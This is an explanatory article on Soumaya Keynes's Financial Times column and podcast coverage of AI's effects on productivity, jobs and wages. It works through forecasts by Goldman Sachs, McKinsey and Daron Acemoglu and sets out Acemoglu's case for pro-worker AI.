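# Soumaya Keynes on AI, jobs and wages

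## Soumaya Keynes and the economics of technology and work

Soumaya Keynes is a British economist and journalist who writes an economics column for the Financial Times (FT) and presents its weekly podcast, The Economics Show. Since May 2024 Keynes has used both to cover generative AI (systems that produce text, code, images or other content on request) and its possible effects on productivity, jobs and pay. The estimates in this coverage come from other economists. Keynes chooses and compares the estimates and questions the people who made them.

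Keynes studied economics at Cambridge and first worked as a policy adviser on banking and credit at the UK Treasury. From 2012 to 2015 Keynes was a researcher at the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a London institute that analyses British tax and public spending, and wrote mainly about pensions and the public finances. In a typical study from 2013, Keynes, Rowena Crawford and Gemma Tetlow compared what different people would receive under the existing state pension, which had several tiers, and under the single flat rate the government was replacing it with. Some people close to retirement stood to gain, especially those who had taken time out of work to look after children, but most younger workers stood to lose.

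In June 2015 Keynes moved to The Economist and first wrote for Free Exchange, a column on new economics research. The form suits a writer who can read several papers on one question and explain why their answers differ, and the FT column on AI from May 2024 does much the same with growth forecasts. Trade soon became Keynes's main subject. Keynes became the magazine's US economics and trade editor in 2018 and its trade and globalisation editor a year later, and won an award for commentary on the first Trump administration's trade policy, according to the Simon & Schuster biography *Soumaya Keynes*. The IFS says the award came from the Society for American Business Editors and Writers. With Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think-tank, Keynes also founded the podcast Trade Talks and wrote a book, *How to Win a Trade War*.

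Keynes joined the FT in July 2023. The Economics Show followed in May 2024.

### What Keynes has published on AI

There is not much of it. One column and five podcast episodes deal with AI in a substantial way and are clearly Keynes's:

| Date | Item | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2024 | Column, "How to get big numbers when predicting AI's effect on growth" | Why forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ |
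| 10 June 2024 | Episode with Martin Wolf, the FT's chief economics commentator | The global economy, with AI and productivity as one topic among several |
| 2 September 2024 | Episode with Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT | AI, productivity, workers and the middle class |
| 12 March 2026 | Episode with John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor of the FT | Signs of AI in the productivity data |
| 8 May 2026 | Episode with Austan Goolsbee, head of the Chicago Federal Reserve | AI, inflation and interest rates |
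| 4 September 2026 | Episode with Dan Kim, a semiconductor analyst | Memory-chip prices and demand from AI data centres |

Only the Acemoglu interview was advertised as covering workers in the notes that the Financial Times published with the show's 2024 episodes. The March 2026 episode, *Is AI (finally) making us more productive?*, and the May 2026 episode, *Will AI help the Fed conquer inflation?*, approach AI through productivity and prices, and the chip episode is about hardware. Keynes writes a weekly column, so there may well be passing remarks on AI in other columns, but AI and work is a small part of her output.

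Of the 50 entries from June 2025 to April 2026 in one listing of the Financial Times podcast *The Economics Show*, only two have "AI" in the title, while six have "trade" or "tariffs". Most of the rest concern central banks, public debt, China, the war in Iran and other macroeconomic matters. Martin Wolf, not Keynes, hosted one of the two AI episodes. It belongs to a series of conversations between Wolf and the economist Paul Krugman that the FT carried on the same feed, and Wolf is plainly the host in the transcript Krugman published in *Talking AI With Martin Wolf*. The FT also credits Keynes's colleague Claire Jones as presenter of an episode in January 2026, and it named no presenter for an episode of 11 September 2026 on the borrowing behind the AI boom.

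Columns are even easier to misattribute. The FT's Chinese site carries English texts of FT columns, often without a byline, including *How to get big numbers when predicting AI's effect on growth*. The attribution to Keynes rests on MIT (2024), which listed the column among press coverage of its researchers' work (and misspelt the name). A similar page on the same site, *Whose job is safe from AI?*, is from Tim Harford's column, The Undercover Economist, though it looks as if Keynes could have written it. Much of the FT's writing on AI and jobs is by other people. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor write a newsletter on the subject, The AI Shift. O'Connor also has a weekly column on work and a book, *We Are Not Machines*, which Allen discussed with O'Connor in *The real risk of AI*.

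Keynes does not endorse a guest's claim merely by airing it on her podcast, The Economics Show.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study AI and work usually model a job as a bundle of tasks, because a machine seldom does everything that a worker does. Nearly all the research that Keynes draws on uses this approach. *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, the title of Lorica's (2026) interview with Neil Thompson, who directs the FutureTech research group at MIT, is a fair summary of the idea.

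In an example with made-up numbers, a contract translator spends ten hours on one document: five writing a draft, two looking up legal terms, two revising and one dealing with the client. The translator earns £30 an hour. If there are no other costs and competition eliminates profits, the document sells for £300.

Now the translator's agency gets a system that writes the draft. This is automation, in which a machine does a task that a worker used to do. Each document takes five hours of human work instead of ten, so labour productivity (output per hour worked) has doubled. If customers order no more documents than before, the agency needs half as many hours from its translators. For some workers, the automated task is almost the whole job, so the job disappears too. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) gives the example of telephone switchboard operators in its discussion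 of a paper on these distinctions by Acemoglu and fellow economists David Autor and Simon Johnson.

If the translator instead still does every task but has a search tool that cuts the time for looking up terms from two hours to one, the tool augments the work. Augmentation means that a machine makes a worker better or faster at a task the worker still does. This is often better for the translator than losing the task, but it also reduces the human work in each document, from ten hours to nine, so it doesn't guarantee more employment. The translator does keep the task, and no other person or machine earns the part of the price that used to pay for it.

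A better tool can also lead people to do more of something. The Conversable Economist blogger has run an academic economics journal since the late 1980s, and used to walk to the library stacks to find the articles that contributors cited. Looking them up online is so much easier that the blogger now checks many more. The task became quicker and the journal presumably became more accurate, but it still needed an editor.

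The third possibility is that a technology creates new tasks, which raise demand for labour. Once machines write first drafts, clients may want somebody to certify that the translation has not changed the meaning of any clause. If that takes an hour and a half, the human work on a document rises from the five hours left after automation to six and a half. The translator may not get those extra hours, because the client may prefer a lawyer.

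Researchers often can't observe which of these is happening, so they measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Drafting and looking up terms fill seven of the translator's ten hours, so exposure measured by hours is 70 per cent. The figure would be the same whether AI took over the drafting or only helped with it, and even if the agency never bought any AI tools. High exposure is therefore weak evidence that a job will disappear. The Burning Glass Institute's *Don't fear the AI 'jobpocalypse'* (2026), a note on an FT article that drew on the institute's research, makes the related point that highly exposed occupations tend to be knowledge work, where AI can automate the routine tasks and improve the complex ones within the same job.

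### Why higher productivity can add jobs or remove them

So far the number of documents has stayed fixed, but it will rise if the price falls. When a machine produces the draft at almost no cost, each document takes five hours of paid work, and competition among agencies pushes its price from £300 to £150. Some customers who used to go without a translation will now buy one.

How many documents customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. A document that takes *h* hours of human work at hourly pay *w* has a price of *w* × *h*. If the elasticity, *ε*, is the same at every price, customers buy a number of documents proportional to (*w* × *h*)^(−*ε*). Total hours are *h* times that number, so with pay held constant they are proportional to *h*^(1−*ε*). A fall in the hours per document therefore raises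 total hours if *ε* is above one, because orders grow faster than the work in each order shrinks, and lowers them if *ε* is below one.

Suppose customers bought 1,000 documents a month before the machine arrived, which gave translators 10,000 hours of work at £30 an hour. The last column of the table shows what happens to pay if the hours can't change, a separate question discussed below.

| Elasticity of demand | Documents sold, pay fixed at £30 | Hours of work, pay fixed at £30 | Hourly pay, hours fixed at 10,000 |
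|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 7,071 | £15 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 10,000 | £30 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 20,000 | £42 |

The technology is identical in all three rows. Doubling productivity can remove almost a third of the work or double it, and the outcome can't be predicted from the technology alone.

This has happened in real industries. The economist James Bessen's paper "Automation and Jobs", which the FT discussed in spring 2026 according to Boston University's *Will AI bring a "jobpocalypse"?* (2026), covers two centuries of American textiles, steel and cars. Employment in these industries grew for decades while productivity rose rapidly, and fell only later. Bessen attributes this to changing demand. When cloth was expensive, people owned very little of it, and they bought much more as the price fell. Once their wardrobes were full, further price cuts sold little extra cloth, so each gain in productivity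 meant fewer workers.

The calculation also depends on how good the machine is, and a mediocre machine can leave translators with less work than a much better one. Imagine that the machine's draft costs £140, barely less than the £150 the agency used to pay a translator. The agency still automates, but the document's price only falls to £290. Even with an elasticity of two, customers then buy about 1,070 documents, which leaves translators with some 5,350 hours of work. The machine replaces translators on the draft but barely lowers the price, so demand hardly grows. (An agency with little competition could produce the same result by keeping the savings as profit.) AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues along these lines that automation can be good for workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them. The argument requires some human task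 to remain a bottleneck, as revising does here. If the machine can also revise, cheaper documents bring translators no work.

The same piece opens with Jack Dorsey's announcement in February 2026 that the payments company Block would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools meant it needed fewer people. Such news concerns the first half of the calculation, how much labour is needed for a given amount of output. The second half, how customers respond to lower prices, takes longer and may show up at other firms.

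### Who else can do the work

Pay stayed at £30 in the middle columns of the table on the assumption that people can take up translation when there is more work and leave for equally good jobs when there is less. In the last column, by contrast, training takes years and nobody joins or leaves, so only pay can adjust. It rises to about £42 an hour if demand is elastic and halves if demand is inelastic. Real occupations fall somewhere between these two cases.

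Technology can also change who is able to do the job. David Autor (2024), a labour economist at MIT, compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards, who help pedestrians across roads. Both make quick decisions that prevent fatal collisions. In 2022 the median controller in the United States earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. A guard's work is hardly less important, but most people could learn it quickly. Controllers earn more because their work takes years of training, which makes their expertise scarce.

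The effect of automating a task therefore depends partly on how much skill the task required. Autor focuses on this question in CEPR's *Automation and the value of expertise* (2025), a podcast recorded at a policy forum in Paris, and has developed the idea in a paper with Thompson. In a column excerpted by MIT News, Harford put their question to FT readers, asking whether AI will do the most skilled part of their jobs or the low-skill part they have never managed to get rid of. Pay is likely to rise if AI does the low-skill part and fall if it does the most skilled part, as happened to the Luddites, skilled English textile workers whose craft was devalued by machinery.

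Drafting may well be the expert part of a translator's job. Suppose that anyone fluent in both languages can tidy up a machine's draft, and that newcomers bring pay down from £30 to £20 an hour. A document now costs £100. With a price elasticity of demand of one, customers buy 3,000 a month, which takes 15,000 hours. Employment in translation rises by half and hourly pay falls by a third. Official job counts would show the rise in employment, but an experienced translator could reasonably consider the change a loss.

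If the machine had taken over only looking things up and routine correspondence, the remaining work would have been harder on average and fewer people could have done it. The more likely result would have been higher pay for a smaller group. In either case, employment and wages can move in opposite directions, so figures for one are a poor guide to the other.

Customers who spend less on translation also have more to spend elsewhere, which creates work, though seldom for the same people in the same town. These changes take time, because diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms after it becomes available, can take decades. Turning the calculation for translators into a national forecast requires estimates of how many tasks AI will affect, how much it will save on each, and how soon.

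## The May 2024 column on AI and productivity growth

In *How to get big numbers when predicting AI's effect on growth*, published in the FT on 10 May 2024, Keynes compares three forecasts of this kind and asks why economists looking at the same technology disagree so much. She sorts their differences by scale, speed and scope. Scale is how much work AI affects and how much it saves, and Keynes asks whether AI will be more like an avocado slicer or a microwave. Speed is how soon firms adopt it. Scope is whether AI only automates existing work or also helps people invent things.

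The investment bank Goldman Sachs had estimated that generative AI could add around 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. The consultancy McKinsey estimated 0.1 to 0.6 points, and Acemoglu estimated at most 0.2. US labour productivity had recently grown by about 1.5 per cent a year, so Goldman's boost would roughly double the rate, while Acemoglu's would be hard to see in the statistics.

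Keynes puts most of the gap down to speed and scale. The forecasts also cover different places and periods, so they are less comparable than they look side by side:

| | Goldman Sachs | McKinsey | Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost to annual growth | About 1.5 points | 0.1 to 0.6 points | At most 0.2 points |
| Place and period | US, for ten years starting when about half of firms use AI | World, 2023 to 2040 | US, the next ten years |
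| Work affected | 25% of tasks open to automation | 8% of US work hours automated by 2030, from a separate report | About 5% of tasks |
| Where the gain comes from | Faster growth in output per worker, as in earlier studies of firms using AI | Freed hours go to equally productive work | A saving of about 15% on the cost of each affected task |

### Goldman Sachs and McKinsey

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published Goldman's forecast in March 2023. They started from a US database that describes the tasks in more than 900 occupations, and judged 13 of its 39 types of work activity to be exposed to generative AI. They left out jobs done mainly outdoors or by physical labour. They assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on the database's seven-point difficulty scale, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. On these assumptions, AI could automate a quarter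 of US work, ranging from 46 per cent in office support to 6 per cent in construction.

The forecast is very sensitive to the difficulty limit. The boost would be 0.3 points a year if AI never got past level 2, and 2.9 points if it reached level 6, which includes analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital.

To get from tasks to a growth forecast, the Goldman economists assumed that AI displaces about 7 per cent of workers, most of whom find slightly less productive jobs. They also assumed that workers whose jobs AI can only partly do become more productive, at a rate in line with studies of firms that adopted earlier kinds of AI, typically 2 to 3 points a year. The second assumption matters more, since the forecast is still 1.2 points with no displacement at all. But firms that adopt a technology early may well be better run than others, and the Goldman economists cautioned that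 results for older AI are hard to extrapolate.

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, from June 2023, covers some 850 occupations and 2,100 work activities. It estimates that existing technology could in principle automate activities taking up 60 to 70 per cent of employees' time, which sounds far more dramatic than a boost to productivity growth of 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points. The difference is mostly because diffusion takes time. Somebody has to build a usable product that costs less than the worker, and then firms have to adopt it. In McKinsey's scenarios, automation reaches half of today's work activities somewhere between 2030 and 2060. Keynes notes that McKinsey drew on historical cases in which adoption took up to 27 years to level off.

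McKinsey's figure also depends on displaced workers moving to activities at least as productive as their 2022 work. If a translator loses half her hours and can't fill them with equally productive work, the economy loses part of the gain.

### Acemoglu's arithmetic

Acemoglu's method is simple enough to redo on paper. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which circulated as a working paper in April 2024, Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem. When some tasks get cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly

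share of work affected × average cost saving on that work.

Multiplying the column's rounded inputs, 5 per cent and 15 per cent, gives 0.75 per cent over ten years, or a little over 0.07 percentage points a year.

AI's effect on overall productivity depends as much on the share of the economy it affects as on the size of the saving there. Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that another doubling of agricultural productivity would barely raise GDP, because farming has become so productive that people now spend most of their money on other things. AI could likewise transform a small part of the economy without much effect on GDP.

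Cunningham (2025) explains in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* that the 5 per cent is the product of two estimates. AI could affect about 20 per cent of US tasks, and firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, which gives 4.6 per cent. The 23 per cent looks like the weaker estimate, because it comes from research by Svanberg and colleagues (2024) on computer vision (systems that interpret images), and there is no particular reason why the same fraction should hold for text and code. If firms could profitably use AI on all the tasks it could affect, the productivity gain would be about 3 per cent over the decade, or 0.3 points a year, in the middle of McKinsey's range.

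Multiplying Keynes's inputs gives less than her ceiling of 0.2, probably because the ceiling allows for extra investment. The multiplication gives the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If AI makes equipment more profitable, firms will buy more of it, and output per hour will rise by more than TFP. Allowing for this, Acemoglu estimates that GDP will rise by around 1 per cent over ten years if the extra investment is modest, and by up to about 1.6 per cent if there is an investment boom. The upper figure is 0.16 percentage points a year, which rounds to 0.2.

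Other economists have since put different numbers into much the same formula. For the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, Alex Arnon doubled the exposed share to 40 per cent, kept the 23 per cent, and let the saving on labour grow from 25 to 40 per cent. He got a gain of 1.5 per cent by 2035, still only 0.15 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel read the evidence on each input more generously and got a median of 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's TFP figure. The size of the estimate therefore depends on the inputs, most of all on how much work firms will find it worthwhile to hand over to AI, and in 2024 there was very little evidence on that.

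### The experiments behind the 15 per cent

Acemoglu's estimate of the cost saving comes from two early studies. One found a 40 per cent gain and the other 14 per cent, for an average labour saving of 27 per cent. Labour makes up a little under three-fifths of the cost of the affected work, so the overall saving is about 15 per cent.

The 40 per cent figure comes from Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In early 2023 they recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, and paid them to complete two short writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, Noy and Zhang had a random half sign up for ChatGPT and the rest sign up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something. Experienced professionals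 then graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

The control group averaged 27 minutes on the second task. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, and the quality of its work was 18 per cent higher. People who had done badly on the first task improved the most, while those who had done well kept their grades and saved time. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 in the control group and 0.14 in the ChatGPT group, so the tool removed more than half of the initial inequality in performance.

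Most participants who used ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing, and the editing they did had no visible effect on their grades. For those twenty minutes, ChatGPT came closer to automating their work than augmenting it. The tasks also suited a chatbot unusually well, because they were self-contained and required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company. Noy and Zhang expected smaller direct effects in real jobs. When they followed up, about a third of those who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked the context they needed.

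The lower figure comes from a study of workers in real jobs. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who had the tool with those still waiting for it. Agents with the tool resolved 14 per cent more problems per hour on average, and novice and low-skilled agents resolved 34 per cent more. In the final version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) put the average at 15 per cent. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

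A newer experiment supports the pattern. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomised trial in customer service on Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce platform, where agents could use, change or ignore an AI assistant's suggestions. Service became faster and customers gave higher ratings. The agents with the lowest ratings beforehand gained the most. Such gains do not necessarily narrow differences in pay.

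Averaging results from a writing exercise and a support desk is a crude way to estimate savings across an economy, and both studies used AI that is now several generations old. But updating the estimate would not change Acemoglu's forecast much. If AI cut labour costs by 40 per cent on every affected task, as it did for Noy and Zhang's writers, the TFP gain over the decade would be about 1 per cent instead of 0.7 per cent.

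Gains on a task can also be mistaken for gains in the finished product. Mert Demirer of MIT and colleagues studied software developers before and after they adopted AI tools. According to Burn-Murdoch's summary in the FT, excerpted by MIT News, AI greatly raised productivity on low-level tasks, but the gains in final products were much smaller. Besides writing the code, somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and find users.

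### Does AI still struggle with hard tasks?

Acemoglu thought that even 0.71 per cent might be too high. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he argues that the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Other tasks are harder because good decisions depend heavily on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Keynes mentions this too, adding "I hear column writing is very hard." Allowing for the harder tasks lowers the forecast to 0.53 per cent.

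AI has since done things that almost any reader in 2024 would have called hard. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Goldman's assumption that AI can handle tasks only up to the difficulty of calculating interest on a building loan looks badly out of date.

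Acemoglu's assumption holds up better, because by "hard" he means tasks that offer no clear feedback and depend on information that is often unwritten. Mathematics is extremely difficult for people, but a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can often check it, so an AI system can practise on a vast number of problems and learn from the results. A manager deciding which of two employees to promote gets no such feedback, and much of the relevant information isn't written down. Carollo and colleagues also cite evidence that AI can complete longer and longer software tasks, but tests can often show whether that work succeeded too.

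The mathematics results make it risky to assume that AI will remain unable to do any particular kind of work for ten years. But if AI became as good at Acemoglu's hard tasks as at the easy ones, his forecast would only return from 0.53 to 0.71 per cent. A much higher forecast would require firms to use AI profitably for far more of their work, or AI to speed up innovation, which his calculation leaves out.

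### The twenty-year wait

The Goldman economists based their timing on electric motors and personal computers. Both led to booms of about a decade, in which US labour productivity grew around 1.5 percentage points a year faster than before. Keynes notes, "Awkwardly, these took 20 years to start." Goldman's decade of rapid growth therefore doesn't start in 2023, and its analysts confirmed in a later note that most of the boost to global GDP would come after 2030.

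This removes much of the apparent conflict with Acemoglu, whose forecast covers only the first ten years. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* puts the boost to US growth at 0.4 points by 2034, which is more than Acemoglu expects but much less than 1.5 points.

Two historical cases are weak evidence for a rule, and it isn't clear which rule they support. If the delay is a fixed 20 years, counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the boom would come in the early 2040s. But in both cases the boom also started when about half of businesses had adopted the technology, and if that is the rule, it could come much sooner. The Goldman economists thought generative AI might spread quickly because anyone can use it by typing ordinary sentences.

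Adoption is harder to measure than this suggests, because a firm with one enthusiastic team counts as an adopter just as a firm that has reorganised around AI does. When Keynes wrote, fewer than one company in 20 reported using generative AI in regular production. Cunningham summarises work for the European Central Bank which found that, by 2025, three-quarters of large firms in the euro area used AI of some kind, but fewer than a quarter of employees used it regularly. Carollo and colleagues found adoption growing rapidly in the United States in 2026, though most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. This fits Briggs's point in Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP* (2024) that productivity would not respond much until firms used AI in their regular work.

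The productivity data show a similar pattern. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had a small effect on US productivity growth so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, sees signs of a small gain but calls them "debatable and not large". Furman also estimates that data-centre construction and the accompanying stock market boom have raised US GDP by about 0.6 per cent, but that increase comes from extra spending, whereas the forecasts in Keynes's column are about output per hour worked.

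These data count against predictions of an immediate boom. A boost of 1.5 points a year from May 2024 would have added nearly 4 per cent to productivity by November 2026, and economists would almost certainly have noticed. But the data can't yet show that Acemoglu was right. His TFP forecast implies a gain of less than 0.2 per cent over the same period, too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, and Goldman also expected little gain by this point.

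### New products and faster research

Keynes suggests that scope may be the bigger question. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes Marginal Revolution, criticised Acemoglu for assuming away the possibility that AI would do new tasks or make new products. Keynes's example is chatbots that impersonate Shakespeare or Elon Musk. Nobody did that work before, so the chatbots save no labour, and a calculation based on cost savings leaves them out. Acemoglu replies in the column that the industry is focused on other things, such as digital advertising. That is a judgement about what companies will build, and it could be wrong even if his arithmetic is right.

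AI's effect on research could be larger. Keynes cites a 2020 study that found that research productivity in the US economy, roughly the growth that a given research effort produces, had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Ben Jones of Northwestern University suggests that if AI helped reverse this decline, the effects could exceed even the most optimistic forecasts based on automation.

The reason is that automating a task raises the level of output once, whereas faster research can raise output's growth rate year after year. In a 2023 forecast that Cunningham also summarises, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive and that their work makes up 60 per cent of the economy. Output then rises by 18 per cent over ten years. If faster innovation also adds one point to annual growth, output nearly doubles within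 20 years, compared with an increase of about a third without AI.

Carollo and colleagues write that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development, including protein research and AI research itself. But saving scientists time doesn't guarantee a matching rise in discoveries. If AI makes it easier to come up with ideas but no easier to test them, untested hypotheses will pile up.

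Suppose, for illustration, that AI freed seven hours of every scientist's 40-hour week. If scientists put all of that time into equally useful research, they would get roughly a fifth more done. That would offset only about four years of decline in research productivity, which has been falling by between 4 and 5 per cent a year on average. Jones's scenario requires AI to do much of the research itself, as it has begun to do in mathematics. In most sciences, AI would also have to speed up experiments, which involve equipment, patients and waiting.

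Keynes ends with questions that the forecasts leave open, "including how the spoils of any growth are shared." She doesn't answer this one, and a higher growth forecast wouldn't settle it. In one scenario modelled by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, AI learns to do all human work within 20 years, growth rises to about 18 per cent a year, and wages fall by around 85 per cent.

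## The September 2024 interview with Daron Acemoglu

Keynes's May column left open how the gains from AI would be shared. Less than four months later, she returned to the subject in *Rethinking the AI boom, with Daron Acemoğlu* (2024), a 31-minute Financial Times interview that also covered the history of technology.

The published summaries include some of Acemoglu's answers but none of Keynes's questions. According to MIT News, he said that with the right government policies, AI could help workers communicate better and control their own data, and could open up possibilities for people in poor or remote places. He also wanted the public debate to recognise "a technically feasible and socially beneficial different direction of technology", which he thought would have a large effect on the tech sector.

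Acemoglu argues for that different direction at length in *Power and Progress* (2023), which he wrote with Simon Johnson, and in later papers. A month after the interview, he, Johnson and James Robinson won the Nobel prize in economics for their work on institutions and prosperity.

### What people choose to build

Acemoglu thinks what people decide to build with a technology matters more than how much it will add to output, which growth forecasts usually estimate by taking the technology as given. "Technology is what you make it to be," he said in Democracy Paradox's *Daron Acemoglu on Technology and the Struggle for Shared Prosperity* (2023).

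Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) illustrate this in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn a median of $79,000 in the United States. The Automator is a headset that tells untrained workers what to do. Airlines would no longer need to pay for years of training, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. The Assistant advises trained mechanics on which tests to run and helps them diagnose rare faults, but it also lets beginners compete with experienced mechanics. Liftoff trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which almost nobody does yet, so the newcomers would not take work from anyone else.

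By the paper's definition, only Liftoff, which creates new tasks, is unambiguously good for workers. A tool that just makes people faster can lower pay when demand is inelastic.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), Acemoglu tells Tyler Cowen that Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers redesigned jobs around their robots and created many new tasks, while American carmakers didn't. If he is right, firms can choose how they use robots, though the American firms wouldn't necessarily have made more money by choosing differently.

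### Why firms might automate too much

Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why firms may need encouragement to buy tools that help workers, even if those tools are very productive. The most precise reason concerns rents, the part of a worker's pay above what she could earn elsewhere.

Suppose the translator from the earlier example earns £30 an hour because she knows her agency's clients well, but could earn only £24 in her next-best job. A machine can do her work for £27. The agency saves £3 an hour by replacing her, and she loses £6. The economy as a whole is £3 worse off, because it spends £27 on a machine to free up labour worth £24. Research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggests that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn rents.

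Managers on bad terms with a union may also prefer machines that make them less dependent on its members. Developers build what these customers want, and start-ups build what the largest AI companies might buy. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the industry's ambition to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They admit that nobody has authoritative figures on how much AI investment goes into automation, so their claim that firms now favour it rests largely on anecdote.

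Acemoglu's low growth forecast fits this argument. AI that saves firms little can still cost workers a lot, as with the £140 draft in the translation example, so a low growth forecast doesn't mean jobs are safe.

Between 1981 and 2016, labour's share of value added in US manufacturing fell from 74 to 46 per cent, a decline that Acemoglu and colleagues associate with automation. Labour's share of national income fell from 58 to 52 per cent. Cowen told Acemoglu that the national share fell only from 62 to 60 per cent if one counts pay in company stock, and that automation has brought prosperity since the Industrial Revolution.

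Acemoglu said that automation reduces labour's share of income but can raise or lower wages. He and Restrepo found that wages fell for factory workers whose tasks, such as welding and painting, went to robots. He credits post-war wage growth mainly to technologies that created new tasks. Cowen objected that these tasks often come from machines too, and Acemoglu agreed. They disagree about whether enough new tasks will appear without anyone trying to create them.

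### The weavers

The main historical case in *Power and Progress* is the British Industrial Revolution. Spinning machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, which at first gave weavers more work. Then factories mechanised weaving too, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century. The new mills needed workers with nimble fingers and a high tolerance for discomfort, and they hired children and unmarried women at low pay.

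The economist David Ricardo, who lived through the Industrial Revolution, first thought that machinery would help workers, then changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) write in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that the textile industry was probably the reason. Output was soaring, but David Autor reckons that working-class living standards took five decades to start rising.

Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the eventual rise in wages mostly to new tasks. New manufacturing industries needed technical workers, railways paid more than the average wage, and growing firms needed clerks and accountants. *Power and Progress* puts more weight on politics. In the Democracy Paradox interview, Acemoglu describes "a protracted struggle" in which people built new institutions and changed the balance of power. The timing suggests that new tasks came first, since British wages were rising by the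 middle of the century and trade unions did not gain full legal status until 1871. Unions may have had more influence on how far wages rose after that.

But few handloom weavers became railway clerks, and new tasks still often go to different people from those who lost the old ones. More than six in ten Americans working in 2018 were in specialities that did not exist in 1940. Until about 1980, many of these specialities were skilled factory and office jobs that did not require a degree. After that, automation removed a lot of production and clerical work, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial. The middle class can therefore shrink even if the total amount of work does not fall.

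### Policies to change what firms choose

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose policies to make automation less attractive to firms, or the alternatives more attractive. The clearest example is tax. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the US taxes hiring people much more heavily than buying software to replace them.

Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $110 in software before tax. If wages are taxed at 25 per cent and software at 5 per cent, the worker costs the firm $125 and the software $115.50, so the firm automates even though the software uses more resources. With equal rates it would keep the worker. But the tax difference only changes the decision when the pre-tax costs are close. If the software cost $20, equal taxes would not save the job. A higher tax on software would also make tools that help workers more expensive.

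Giving workers control over their data is meant to make copying their skills more expensive. AI companies train their systems on the work of translators, journalists and artists, usually without paying them, and employers increasingly train systems on the performance of their best staff. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "expertise theft" and want the law to give workers more ownership of what they know and create. A firm that had to pay for an employee's expertise would save less by automating it, and the employee would have more reason to keep learning. A single translator might not get much for her data, because a company could buy similar data from thousands of others, so workers would probably have to bargain as a group.

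The government could also use its own spending. Public insurance programmes paid for 43 per cent of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health care in 2023, and 92 per cent of school spending is public. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest, for example, that public insurers could set their payments to support nurse practitioners who use AI. There is a precedent in a 2009 law that paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records and penalised those that did not. Afterwards, the share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in under a decade. The law shows that governments can speed up adoption, but it is harder to pick the technology that is best for workers.

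Other proposals include research grants for tools that work well alongside people, and tougher antitrust enforcement, so that start-ups depend less on selling to the largest AI companies. In an earlier list of federal priorities, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative (2023) also called for limits on workplace surveillance. A firm that can watch its staff constantly has less need to motivate them with good pay.

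### Autor's more hopeful case

Autor draws a more hopeful lesson from much the same history in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024). Computers made information easy to get, which made the judgement of doctors, lawyers and other experts more valuable. They also automated much of the office and factory work in the middle of the pay scale. Autor thinks AI could do the reverse by helping people with less training make some of the decisions that those experts make now.

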